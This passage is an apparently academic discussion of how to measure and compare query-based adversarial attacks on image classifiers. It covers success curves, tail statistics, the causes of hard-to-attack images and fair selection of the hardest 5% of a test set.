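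An attack can also stop making progress because the remaining images have no adversarial examples to find. On the same network with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, Square Attack ran up to 50 times on each image with 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries in total, and left 88.25% of the digits correctly classified. The best white-box result at the time was 88.13%. Since two very different kinds of attack came this close, most of the remaining digits probably have no adversarial example within that limit. The agreement doesn't prove this, because both attacks could be missing the same examples.

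Some curves keep rising slowly instead of going flat. Against Inception-v3 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries over all its successes but only 352 on the images that SimBA and Bandits also broke. SimBA broke 64.5% of the images, so the shared set can't be larger than that. If it is that large, Square Attack averaged about 2,800 queries on the other 28.4% that it broke. Andriushchenko et al. call these images the "hard" cases, and Square Attack broke them at query counts where SimBA's curve was already flat.

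### Curves that cross

Curves cross when one attack is better at small budgets and another at large ones. The $\ell_2$ test on ResNet-50 by Liu and colleagues includes results for four budgets:

| Attack | 100 queries | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| CGBA | 9.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 34.0% |
| SurFree | 8.5% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Tangent | 8.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 61.5% |
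| DPAttack, fixed block size | 14.5% | 34.5% | 44.5% | 67.5% |

At 100 queries, CGBA is ahead of SurFree, and SurFree is ahead of Tangent. At 5,000 queries the order is reversed, and Tangent has broken almost twice as many images as CGBA.

The reversal is less dramatic than it looks, because CGBA's early lead is tiny. At 100 queries, CGBA succeeded on 18 of the 200 images, SurFree on 17 and Tangent on 16, so a paper with a budget of 100 would have found no real difference between them. The gaps in the last column are too large to be due to chance, with 68 successes for CGBA, 104 for SurFree and 123 for Tangent.

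On DenseNet-121 the three attacks follow the same pattern, rising from 8.5%, 7.5% and 7.0% to 37.0%, 53.0% and 66.0%. The pattern changes on ViT-B-32, a network with a different design. There, CGBA leads at 100, 500 and 1,000 queries, and at 5,000 it reaches 52.5%, ahead of SurFree at 47.0% and only three points behind Tangent. Other curves change shape too. For example, Bounce with a targeted start ends at 9.0% on ResNet-50 and 57.5% on ViT-B-32. A plateau or crossing depends on the attack, the classifier and the distortion limit, and may disappear if any of the three changes.

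In the results from Lord and colleagues, the curves cross at a much higher success rate. ODS-RGF, a competing attack to GFCS, uses the random combinations of surrogate directions from the start. On Inception-v3 with one surrogate, GFCS had a median of 18 queries and ODS-RGF 77, so GFCS was clearly ahead for the easier half of the images. But GFCS failed on 28 of the 2,000 images and ODS-RGF on only one, so the curves must have crossed before 10,000 queries. Lord and colleagues suggest using ODS-RGF as the fallback inside GFCS, which would probably reduce the failures but make the attack more complicated.

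Their graphs show 95% confidence intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the images. They left out averages because they consider a mean inappropriate for distributions with such long tails.

### Slow or stuck

All success curves flatten in the end, because fewer and fewer images are left to break. To see whether an attack is still making progress, it helps to divide by the number of images that remain. Let $U(q)=1-S(q)$ be the unbroken share. Between budgets $q_1$ and $q_2$, unbroken images fall at an average rate of

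$$\lambda=\frac{\ln U(q_1)-\ln U(q_2)}{q_2-q_1}.$$

Statisticians call this a hazard rate. Over a short interval, it is the share of the remaining images that break per query. The logarithms allow for the fact that this remainder shrinks during the interval. Applied to the table above, the formula gives these rates per 1,000 queries:

| Attack | 100 to 500 queries | 500 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
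|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| CGBA | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| SurFree | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Tangent | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

In the last interval, HopSkipJump broke only one of the 181 images it had left at 1,000 queries, using up to 4,000 more queries on each, or more than 700,000 in total. CGBA is slow, but it broke 32 of its remaining 164 images in the same interval. Tangent's rate hardly drops after 500 queries, which is why its lead over SurFree grew. A rate of 0.17 means about 15% of the remaining images break in each further 1,000 queries.

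Tangent has a higher rate than DPAttack in the last column, but the two rates are for different sets of images. At 1,000 queries, DPAttack had 111 images left and Tangent had 150. Tangent's 150 probably included many easier images that DPAttack had already broken, so the higher rate doesn't show that Tangent is better on hard images. A fair comparison would use the same images for both.

Small numbers also make it hard to tell a slow attack from a stuck one. Suppose ten images remain, and the attack makes another 5,000 queries on each without breaking any. Even if the true rate were 0.06 successes per 1,000 queries, there would be a 5% chance of seeing this apparent plateau, and at that rate half of the ten images would break within about 11,600 further queries each.

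### A simple model of a long tail

A falling rate does not have to mean that the attack is getting worse. Suppose that each query on image $i$ succeeds with a fixed probability $p_i$, regardless of what happened before. The image survives $q$ queries with probability $(1-p_i)^q$, and the expected unbroken share is the average of this over all images:

$$U(q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^q .$$

If half the images have $p=0.01$ and the other half $p=0.0001$, 48% are still unbroken after 500 queries, nearly all of them from the harder half. The average success rate per query on these unbroken images is therefore about a thirtieth of the initial rate, although no image has become harder to attack. If every image had the average probability, 0.00505, only 8% would remain unbroken.

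Real test sets contain more than two levels of difficulty. A convenient way to describe a whole range is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. A small $a$ puts many images close to $p=0$. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^q$ and integrating gives

$$U(q)=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+q)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+q)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,q^{-a}\quad\text{for large } q,$$

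where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Halving the unbroken share takes $2^{1/a}$ times the budget. For $a=0.5$, that is four times.

The last few per cent therefore take many more queries. If an attack with $a=0.5$ reaches 95% at 2,500 queries, it needs about 10,000 to reach 97.5% and 62,500 to reach 99%. If all images were equally hard, an attack that reached 95% at 2,500 queries would reach 99% at about 3,840.

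The result doesn't depend on the exact Beta shape. After $q$ queries, nearly all images with $p$ well above $1/q$ have broken, so the survivors are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/q$. If the density near zero behaves like $p^{a-1}$, the share of such images is proportional to $q^{-a}$. The average chance of survival therefore falls as a power of the query budget, with an exponent that depends only on the hardest images, even though each image's own chance falls exponentially.

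The average $p$ of the surviving images is $a/(a+b+q)$, so at large budgets it halves whenever the budget doubles. If $a$ is below 1, every image would break eventually, but the mean number of queries needed to break an image is infinite, so the capped mean keeps growing roughly as $Q^{1-a}$. With $a=0.5$, quadrupling the budget doubles the capped mean.

A plateau requires a group of images with $p=0$. If their share is $\pi$, then $U(q)$ falls towards $\pi$ instead of zero, and the rate eventually drops faster than $1/q$. In the pure Beta model, the steepness of $U$ on a log-log plot increases towards $a$ and never decreases. HopSkipJump's results for ResNet-50 don't fit that model. Between 500 and 1,000 queries, its unbroken share fell roughly as $q^{-0.024}$. Had this trend continued, HopSkipJump would have broken about seven more images by 5,000 queries, but it broke one. The exponent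 rests on three images, so this is only a hint. For Tangent, the same exponent was still rising, from 0.07 in the first interval to 0.41 in the last, so it would be premature to extrapolate that curve to the hardest 5%.

Real attacks also adapt, which is not part of the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues looked at several images that take Square Attack many queries and found that the correct label's lead shrank gradually, with few individual changes making much difference. For such an image, the chance of success is practically zero on the first query and increases as the lead shrinks. The power law can still fit the curve if the number of queries needed varies enough from image to image, but then $a$ describes only the curve and $p_i$ has no literal meaning.

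### Curves of distortion

Tests of decision-based attacks often plot the remaining distortion against the number of queries instead. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) proposed one such attack, qFool, in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*. Like HopSkipJump, qFool uses many small random changes to estimate which way the border between right and wrong labels faces, but it then searches in that direction from the original image to find a new border point, where it repeats the process. It keeps making queries at one point only while its distortion curve is falling steeply enough.

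qFool can restrict its random changes to a smaller set of smooth patterns. Its inventors describe the benefit either as less distortion for the same number of queries or as fewer queries for the same distortion. The first compares two distortion curves vertically and the second horizontally.

Comparing median distortion curves horizontally, at a fixed distortion limit, shows how many queries each attack needs for its success curve at that limit to reach 50%. If two median curves cross once, for example at a distortion of 3, the attack with the lower median at small query budgets breaks half of the images with fewer queries for limits above 3, and the other attack does so for limits below 3. The crossing doesn't show how the attacks compare on the hardest 5% of images. That would take a graph of the 95th percentile of distortion, the value that only 5% of the images exceed.

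### Ranking attacks by area

The capped mean is an area, so the area between two success curves is the difference between their capped means. Where the curves cross, the area on one side of the crossing is subtracted from the area on the other. In the ResNet-50 test, SurFree has the lower capped mean at a budget of 1,000 queries (831, against 854 for Tangent), but Tangent has the lower one at 5,000 (2,753, against 3,133 for SurFree).

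The area under the success curve and its height can rank attacks differently even at one budget. At 100 queries, CGBA had broken the most images of these three attacks, but it also had the highest capped mean, at 97.6 queries against 97.0 for Tangent and 95.2 for SurFree, because its successes came late. They took 73 queries on average, compared with 43 for SurFree. The differences are far too small to matter in practice.

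Another option is to plot the highest success rate that any attack reaches at each budget and measure how far each attack falls below it. The area between this upper curve and an attack's own curve equals the attack's capped mean minus a constant, so it ranks the attacks in the same order as the capped mean. The distances change whenever a new attack raises the upper curve.

All of this requires a linear query axis. Many graphs use a logarithmic one, where the distance from 100 to 200 queries is the same as from 5,000 to 10,000. There, A's early lead over B is 95 points high and one doubling wide, while B's later lead is only 5 points high. B's area would need 19 doublings beyond query 6,000 to catch up with A's, which means a budget of about 3.1 billion queries, compared with 7,900 on a linear axis. Measuring area on a logarithmic axis is reasonable if each doubling of the budget matters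 equally, but it gives almost no weight to the hardest images.

A curve of success rate against query budget doesn't show which images broke, whatever axes are used. Andriushchenko et al. ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 ten times with different random choices, and with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 the average was 638 ± 12 queries. The ten curves must have been very similar, but that does not tell us whether the same images needed many queries each time. Two different attacks can also have identical curves. If each breaks 95 of 100 images, they may have failed on the same five, so that running both leaves five unbroken, or on two separate sets of five, so that running both breaks all 100.

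## Why some images are hard to attack

If an attack's success curve stops short of 100%, the curve doesn't show why the remaining images survived. There are four plausible causes:

| Cause | What it depends on | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The image lies far from the decision boundary | Image and classifier | Measure the smallest change that alters the label |
| The search is trapped | Attack as well | Restart the attack elsewhere, or lift the distortion limit |
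| The gradient or score misleads the search | Attack as well | Compare predicted changes with real ones, or run an attack that ignores the gradient |
| No adversarial example exists within the limit | Image, classifier and limit | Run a complete verifier |

An image's distance from the decision boundary, the border between right and wrong labels, is the same for every attack. Traps and misleading gradients depend on how an attack searches, so a different attack may easily fool the model on the same image.

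### Telling the causes apart

Only a proof can show that an image has no adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

Their verifier handles networks made of piecewise-linear parts. The most common such part is the ReLU, which outputs $y=\max(x,0)$. The verifier first calculates a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on $x$ over all allowed changes to the picture. If $l$ is at least zero or $u$ is at most zero, the ReLU acts as a plain linear function. Otherwise the verifier adds a variable $a$, which can only be 0 or 1, and requires

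$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a).$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $y=x$, and setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$. A solver then searches for an allowed image on which a wrong label scores higher than the correct one. If the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists.

For one MNIST classifier with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved that the other 95.62% had none. (The 4.38% includes any images the classifier already got wrong, because their definition of an adversarial example allows a change of zero.) A query attack under the same limit would fail on at least 95.62% of the images, however many queries it made. Those images would all tie as the hardest, so choosing a "hardest 5%" from them would be arbitrary.

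The verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack across the tested networks. Some images had therefore survived the attack even though an adversarial example existed. The verifier is slow because each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases to check. The tests covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a usual time limit of 1,200 seconds per image. For large ImageNet networks, the usual substitute is a strong white-box attack, which can prove that an adversarial example exists but not that there is none.

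In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) designed tests for cases where gradient-based attacks fail on images they should break. To detect a misleading gradient, they sample 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 of the image. If the loss, the number the attack is meant to reduce, changes by an average of 10% or more over such a small distance, the gradient is probably useless. They also flag an image if its gradient is zero or can't be computed.

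Pintor's group detect a trapped search by removing the distortion limit. Without the limit, an attacker can replace the tiger cat with a photograph of a bus, so an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack still fails, it has probably got stuck in a region where no small step helps. Misleading gradients and programming errors can cause the same failure, so the group check for those first. The RamBoAttack paper, which introduces a decision-based attack, attributes the failures of earlier attacks on hard images to trapped searches.

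A slow search can look trapped if it runs out of iterations. Pintor's group treats a search as unfinished if its best loss improved by at least 1% of the total range in the last ten iterations. This check needs only a record of the best loss so far, so it would also work for score-based attacks such as Square Attack. An unfinished search needs more iterations before anyone draws conclusions about the image.

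An image can also seem hard to attack because of a flaw in the attack's code. Pintor and colleagues found such a flaw in four widely used software libraries. Their versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient while staying within the distortion limit, returned the last picture they had tried instead of the best one. An image could therefore count as unbroken even though the attack had already broken it. Passing all the tests doesn't prove that an image is safe, because the tests only detect known kinds of failure.

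### Pictures of the decision boundary

Zheng and colleagues tested the query-based attacks in BlackboxBench on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They sorted the images by the number of queries each one took, plotted the results, and concluded that on some images every attack either fails or needs a great many queries. They saw this with both score-based and decision-based attacks.

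The plot supports that conclusion only if the images are in the same order for every attack. If they are sorted separately for each attack, every line rises to the right even when the attacks completely disagree about which images are hard. The paper's description doesn't make clear which ordering the plot uses.

Zheng and colleagues classified images as hard if they were in the top 30% by number of queries, medium from 30% to 60%, and easy from 60% to 90%, which leaves the 10% with the fewest queries unlabelled. The hard group is six times as large as a group of only the hardest 5% would be, so it may mix images that took many queries to break with images that no attack broke. The easy group may include images that were never attacked. The score-based results record zero queries when an attack could not start, presumably because ResNet-50 already misclassified the image. If that happened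 for 20% of the images, they would fill the unlabelled 10% and a third of the easy group.

The paper then uses dbViz to show the boundaries around selected images from each group. This tool takes a flat slice through the space of pictures and colours each point by the label the classifier gives it. In these slices, the hard images lay far from any boundary, while the easy ones were close to a boundary or surrounded by small regions with different labels. Zheng's group conclude that distance from the boundary is an important reason why some images are hard to attack.

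That is plausible, but a handful of slices can't establish it, partly because a flat slice will usually miss the nearest boundary. ResNet-50 normally takes pictures with $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values. Suppose the nearest boundary is flat and lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. A randomly oriented slice through the image would typically meet it about 300 away, because the directions in the slice are nearly parallel to the boundary. For comparison, an all-black picture and an all-white one are only 388 apart. The boundaries visible in a slice are therefore mostly more distant ones.

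Distance might still be the right explanation, since images far from the boundaries visible in the slices may also tend to be far from the nearest boundary. But the easy images were closer to boundaries and also had more fragmented surroundings, and the slices can't separate the two effects. A stronger test would estimate the distance to the nearest boundary for all 1,000 images and compare it with the number of queries needed to attack each one.

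The same paper compares PGD with the score-based attack NES. PGD can succeed on an image where NES fails or needs far more effort. If PGD succeeds within the same distortion limit, an adversarial example exists, so NES must have failed for another reason. Part of the difficulty comes from how much of the model the attacker can see. Distance still matters, because a longer route takes more steps and NES needs a batch of queries for each step.

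Part of what makes an image hard to attack may be visible in the image itself. *OTI* (2026), a paper on judging from an image alone how easy it is to attack, reports that images are easier when the main object is small or when texture and contrast are weak. For example, an attack called DeCoWA tended to fail on pictures with large harps and succeed on those with smaller ones. It also did better on murky underwater photographs of sturgeon than on clear ones taken above water. These tendencies don't measure how far an image is from a particular classifier's decision boundary.

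### Measuring the distance

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measured the smallest change needed for a successful attack on each image in CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They used FGSM, a very simple white-box attack that calculates the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the same amount. They called an image "attackable" if a change below 0.05 was enough and "robust" if it took more than 0.39. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, 0.39 is about 99 steps, far more than the common CIFAR-10 limit of eight.

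This measurement also depends on the attack. When Raina and Gales switched to the stronger PGD, they lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. An image may therefore look far from the boundary partly because FGSM is bad at finding the boundary's nearest point.

They then trained small neural networks to predict which images were attackable or robust from the images' internal representations in VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet classifiers. They tested these networks on new images and a fourth classifier, a wide ResNet, that was not used in training. For comparison, they tried to make the same predictions from how confident the classifiers were in their labels.

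The results below are F1 scores for detecting two classes of images: those that are attackable on all four classifiers and those that are robust on all four. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, combines precision, the share of flagged images that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the detector flags.

| Images to detect | Detector | Confidence of the three known classifiers | Confidence of the wide ResNet |
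|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.660 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.792 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.251 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.565 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

Confidence is nearly as good as the detector for finding attackable images but almost useless for finding robust ones. The detector does much better on robust images, though it is still wrong about many of them. With PGD, its scores for robust images fall to 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.233 on CIFAR-100, while confidence scores at most 0.008. However, confidence does better than the detector, about 0.50 to 0.435, on the full set of CIFAR-10 images that are robust on the wide ResNet, whether or not they are robust elsewhere.

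The low scores for robust images are partly due to their rarity. If a class makes up a share $p$ of the images, flagging every image gives an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$. Raina and Gales report the best score over all thresholds, including the one that flags everything, so a reported score $F$ implies that

$$p\le\frac{F}{2-F}.$$

The lowest score in each row limits the share of images that can be robust on all four classifiers to at most about 1.5% for CIFAR-10 and 1.3% for CIFAR-100. Most of the hardest 5% of images for any one CIFAR-10 classifier must therefore fall short of the 0.39 threshold on at least one of the four.

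Images that are easy to attack on one classifier seem to stay easy on others more consistently than hard images stay hard. The same calculation, applied to the paper's scores for images that are attackable on the wide ResNet but on none of the other three classifiers, puts their share at no more than about 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on CIFAR-100.

### Does distance predict effort?

*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (Xu, Wang and Lu, 2026) tested whether a distance estimated before an attack predicts how long the attack will take. The attacks targeted YOLOv8s, an object detector that draws boxes around the things in a scene and labels them. An attack succeeded if at least one person detected in the original image was no longer detected. The tests used an $\ell_2$ limit of 2 and two sets of outdoor scenes, BDD100K and EventPed.

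Their estimate, Quad-CLEVER, starts with the margin $g$, which is the logarithm of the detector's confidence in a person minus the logarithm of its detection threshold. The person vanishes when the margin reaches zero. Let $b$ be the length of the gradient and $\kappa$ the curvature in the direction of steepest descent. After a move of length $r$ in that direction, the margin is approximately $g-br+\tfrac12\kappa r^2$, which first reaches zero at

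$$r=\frac{2g}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa g}}.$$

If $g=1$, $b=2$ and there is no curvature, the estimated distance is 0.50. With a curvature of 1, it is 0.59, because the slope flattens along the way. If $2\kappa g$ is larger than $b^2$, the margin stops falling before it reaches zero, so the equation has no real solution. This is a one-dimensional example of a trapped search. For a scene with several people, the score is the smallest of their distances.

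Xu and colleagues compared this score with the number of iterations before the first success. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For PGD, the correlation was 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. For TOG, a white-box attack designed for object detectors, it was 0.607 on BDD100K and 0.701 on EventPed.

This is much better evidence for the distance explanation than slices of the boundary, but the PGD correlations are high partly because PGD moved in steps of 0.005. Covering a distance of 0.5 takes about 100 such steps if the gradient keeps pointing the right way, so the number of steps is then just another measure of distance. The lower correlations for TOG are probably a better guide to other kinds of attack. The correlation could be even weaker for query attacks that try random changes.

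### When the gradient misleads the attack

Distance alone can't explain why one attack succeeds on an image where another fails. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports many such cases for pixel-sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. The standard test, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS. sPGD is a white-box attack that uses the gradient to choose pixels and colours, and Sparse-RS is a black-box random search over them.

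The table shows the percentage of images that each attack failed to break within 10,000 iterations or queries. The first two networks were trained with sparse adversarial training, using adversarial examples generated by sPGD. sTRADES is a variant of this method. XCiT is an ImageNet network trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Network | Pixels allowed | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | All three combined |
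|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| XCiT, ImageNet | 50 | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 28.4% |

On the two networks with sparse training, sPGD leaves 75 to 84% of the images unbroken, while Sparse-RS leaves 35 to 61%. On XCiT, Sparse-RS leaves more images unbroken (40.3%) than the better version of sPGD (30.5%). On sAT, the simple random search breaks more than half of the images that sPGD fails to break.

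The gradient describes what happens after a very small change, but turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at pixel $i$, $v$ the change to that pixel and $\Delta m$ the resulting change in the correct label's lead. The paper proves that

$$|\Delta m-\langle g_i,v\rangle|\le\frac{\lambda_i C}{2},$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda_i$ measures how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel changes. The product $\langle g_i,v\rangle$ is the change that the gradient predicts. If $\lambda_i$ is large, the prediction may even have the wrong sign.

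To see how often this matters, the researchers stopped searches partway through and compared the benefit the gradient predicted for adding each pixel with the real benefit. The rank correlation was −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES, so pixels with a higher predicted benefit tended to be slightly worse than average. sPGD accepts every step, including those that weaken the attack, whereas Sparse-RS is protected from misleading gradients because it checks each change before accepting it.

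A further experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. The paper's own attack, GRS, uses the gradient to suggest changes but keeps only those that help. On sTRADES, it left 58.0% of the images unbroken, but 87.2% when the researchers made it accept every suggestion. Across the networks in this experiment, accepting every suggestion left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken.

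An idealized example from the paper shows why the acceptance rule matters. An image has 1,024 pixels, the attacker may change 20, and the attack succeeds if it changes any 10 of 50 "helpful" pixels. If the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step can expect at most one success in about 70 million steps, while a random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300.

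XCiT is different because its gradient is useful. Early in the search, changes based on the gradient were 4.3 times as likely to help as Sparse-RS's random ones. Sparse-RS is not misled on XCiT, but it doesn't use the gradient and may run out of queries. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Sparse-RS, because an iteration of sPGD takes about three times as much computation as a query.

The measurements don't explain why GRS did better than Sparse-RS on sTRADES when the gradient seemed to be a poor guide. GRS left 3.4 percentage points fewer images unbroken, a gap that was very unlikely to be due to chance according to a paired test. The paper leaves the question open.

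### Passing survivors to the next attack

Sparse-AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its attacks breaks it. A classifier is robust on an image only if no allowed change fools it, so one adversarial example is enough to show that it isn't robust, however many other attacks fail. If Sparse-AutoAttack averaged the attacks' success rates instead, adding a weak attack would make the classifier look more robust.

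This is also why later members run only on the images that earlier ones failed to break. Breaking an image a second time would not change the result, so skipping it saves computation. If a unit is 10,000 passes through the network, running all three attacks in full takes 7 units per image, 3 for each version of sPGD and 1 for Sparse-RS. The order of the attacks doesn't change the final list of unbroken images, but it affects the amount of computation. On sAT, starting with Sparse-RS would leave 35.2% of the images for the other two, for a total of at most $1+0.352\times3+0.352\times3\approx3.1$ units per image. Starting with the two versions of sPGD could take about 6.0.

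However, the records of such a test do not reliably show which images are hard for each attack. Projected sPGD left 305 of the 1,000 XCiT images unbroken, and the other two attacks together broke only 21 of those. If they had run only on those 305 images, their combined success rate would have been 7%, although Sparse-RS alone breaks 59.7% of the full set. There would also be no Sparse-RS query counts for the other 695 images.

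### How much difficulty attacks share

The full results for each attack show which images resisted all three attacks and which resisted only some. On sAT, unprojected sPGD failed to break 1,500 of 2,000 images. The other two attacks also failed on 704 of these, but at least one of them broke the remaining 796 (53%). A much larger share of the failures overlapped on XCiT, where 284 of the 305 images that projected sPGD failed to break (93%) also resisted the other two attacks. Sparse-RS failed on those 284 and 119 others.

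Some shared failures are images that a better attack can break. GRS broke 66 of the 704 on sAT and 50 of the 284 on XCiT. The number of shared failures is therefore only an upper limit on the number of images that have no adversarial example.

Attacks that work in similar ways rank images by difficulty more similarly. Raina and Gales ranked images by the smallest change that FGSM needed and compared this ranking with those from five other white-box attacks, including PGD. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.95, even though the attacks needed changes of different sizes.

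Xu and colleagues compared the hardest 20% of images for PGD with the hardest 20% for TOG. The two sets had 70.6% of their images in common on BDD100K and 80.2% on EventPed, compared with the 20% expected by chance. On EventPed, 95.4% of the hardest 10% for PGD were also in the hardest 20% for TOG. They calculated Quad-CLEVER before running any attack, and its hardest 20% shared 85.2% of its images with PGD's on BDD100K. On EventPed, it shared 73.1% with PGD's and 64.8% with TOG's.

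The exact overlaps may be unreliable. Images that survive all 500 iterations tie for hardest, so if they make up more than a fifth of the set, the overlap depends on how ties are broken. Some disagreement between PGD and TOG may also be due to chance, and measuring how much two runs of the same attack agree would help show how much.

High agreement between these attacks also doesn't prove that the images are hard in themselves. PGD, TOG and FGSM all follow gradients, so a misleading gradient could defeat all three on the same images. An image that is far from the boundary, or has no adversarial example within the limit, is hard for every attack on that classifier, while a trap or a misleading gradient affects only the attacks that are vulnerable to it. Short of a proof, the best evidence that an image is hard in itself is therefore that it resists attacks with different weaknesses, such as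 one that follows the gradient and one that ignores it.

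## Choosing the hardest 5% without favouring an attack

Choosing a hard subset means deciding how many images to include and which attacks' results to use in selecting them. These choices can determine which attack looks better. Suppose someone collects the images on which Attack A failed in a particular run and then tries Attack B on them. A's success rate on that subset is zero by construction, so B can't do worse, even if the two attacks are equally good.

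A complete rule for selecting the hardest images specifies how many images to select, the attack or attacks whose results determine which images count as hard (the reference attack), and how many runs each query count is based on.

### A share or a threshold

Choosing a fixed share of the images, such as the hardest 5%, sets the sample size in advance. However, those images might take 500 queries each on one classifier and survive every attack on another. A fixed threshold, such as every image that takes more than 1,000 queries, means the same thing to an attacker who pays per query, whatever the classifier, but it could select three images for one classifier and 600 for the next.

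Xu and colleagues used thresholds to sort street scenes into easy, medium and hard before deciding how many iterations to run on each. They set the thresholds on a separate calibration set. This stops the test results from influencing the thresholds, but the share of test images above each one can then differ from the share in the calibration set.

A fixed share also produces ties when the reference attack fails on too many images. If it fails on 80 of 1,000 images, a rival that breaks 30 of those 80 could have a success rate anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on which 50 are chosen. The experimenter can raise the budget until fewer than 50 images survive, draw 50 at random, or keep all 80 and call them the hardest 8%. Keeping all 80 is the simplest option, and nobody can accuse the experimenter of choosing among the tied images to favour an attack.

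### The tail mean

The tail mean appeared earlier as part of the area above the success curve, but it is easier to calculate from a sorted list of query costs. If $c_{(1)}$ is the highest of the $N$ costs, with failures capped as before, $c_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, and $h$ is the whole-number part of $0.05N$, then

$$T=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}c_{(j)}.$$

For attacks A and B, this again gives 10,000 and 6,000.

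Finance has used the same statistic for decades under the name expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, calculate it the same way, by sorting the outcomes and averaging the worst ones. They wanted it to replace value at risk, which is the smallest loss among those worst outcomes and so doesn't reflect how large the other losses are. For attacks, the equivalent of value at risk is the 95th percentile of the number of queries. Two attacks could both have a 95th percentile of 3,000 queries even if one breaks every remaining image by query 3,500 and the other breaks none of them.

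Acerbi and Tasche also handle ties at the cut-off by averaging exactly the chosen share of images. Suppose that, out of 100 images, two take 10,000 queries each and the next six take 4,000 each. The hardest five are the two at 10,000 and any three of the six, which gives a tail mean of 6,400. Averaging every image at or above the cut-off would include eight images and give 5,500. The attack's own tail mean is the same whichever three of the six are included.

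Their paper includes a short proof that the expected shortfall of two portfolios combined is never more than the sum of their separate shortfalls. The proof relies on a fact that also applies to attacks. An attack's average over any 50 images can't be higher than its average over its own 50 hardest images. A's tail mean is therefore the worst score A could get on any 50 images. Comparing it with B's average on A's 50 hardest images is unfair to A, because B's average there is better than B's own worst score.

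The tail mean depends on the query budget even more than the capped mean does. Raising the budget to 20,000 queries would double A's tail mean to 20,000 if A still failed on its five hard images, while B's would stay at 6,000.

"Tail" has a different meaning in research on language models. In *Tail-aware Adversarial Attacks*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) study attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Their tail consists of the rare, most harmful answers that one model gives, and they report that repeated sampling raised the success rate of existing attacks by up to 48%. (The later version, renamed *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, gives up to 37%.) An ordinary image classifier always returns the same scores for the same picture, so repeated sampling would reveal no such tail. Here, the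 tail consists of different images.

### What a 5% list contains

A simple model shows how the list of hardest images changes with the share selected. In this model, there is no query budget, and the base-10 logarithm of the number of queries needed per image is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of the images then need between a third and three times the median number of queries.

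| Share | Images out of 1,000 | Cheapest image on the list, relative to the median | Tail mean, relative to the mean over all images | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 14.6 times | 12.0 times | 12% |
| 5% | 50 | 6.6 times | 6.2 times | 31% |
| 10% | 100 | 4.4 times | 4.5 times | 45% |
| 20% | 200 | 2.6 times | 3.1 times | 62% |

A 1% list isolates the most extreme images, but ten images are too few to compare attacks. A 20% list has plenty of images, but some take only 2.6 times as many queries as the median image, and including them could hide a difference between attacks on the hardest few. A 5% list is a compromise in which every image clearly takes many queries, and a test set of a few thousand still provides a hundred or more images.

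The attack's failure rate also affects which images make the list. If an attack fails on 3% of the images, a 1% list contains only failures, while a 5% list also includes the images that the attack took longest to break. SimBA failed on 12.7% of the images in one of the tests described earlier, so a 5% list would contain only failures, and a list would have to be longer than 12.7%, such as 20%, to include images that SimBA broke.

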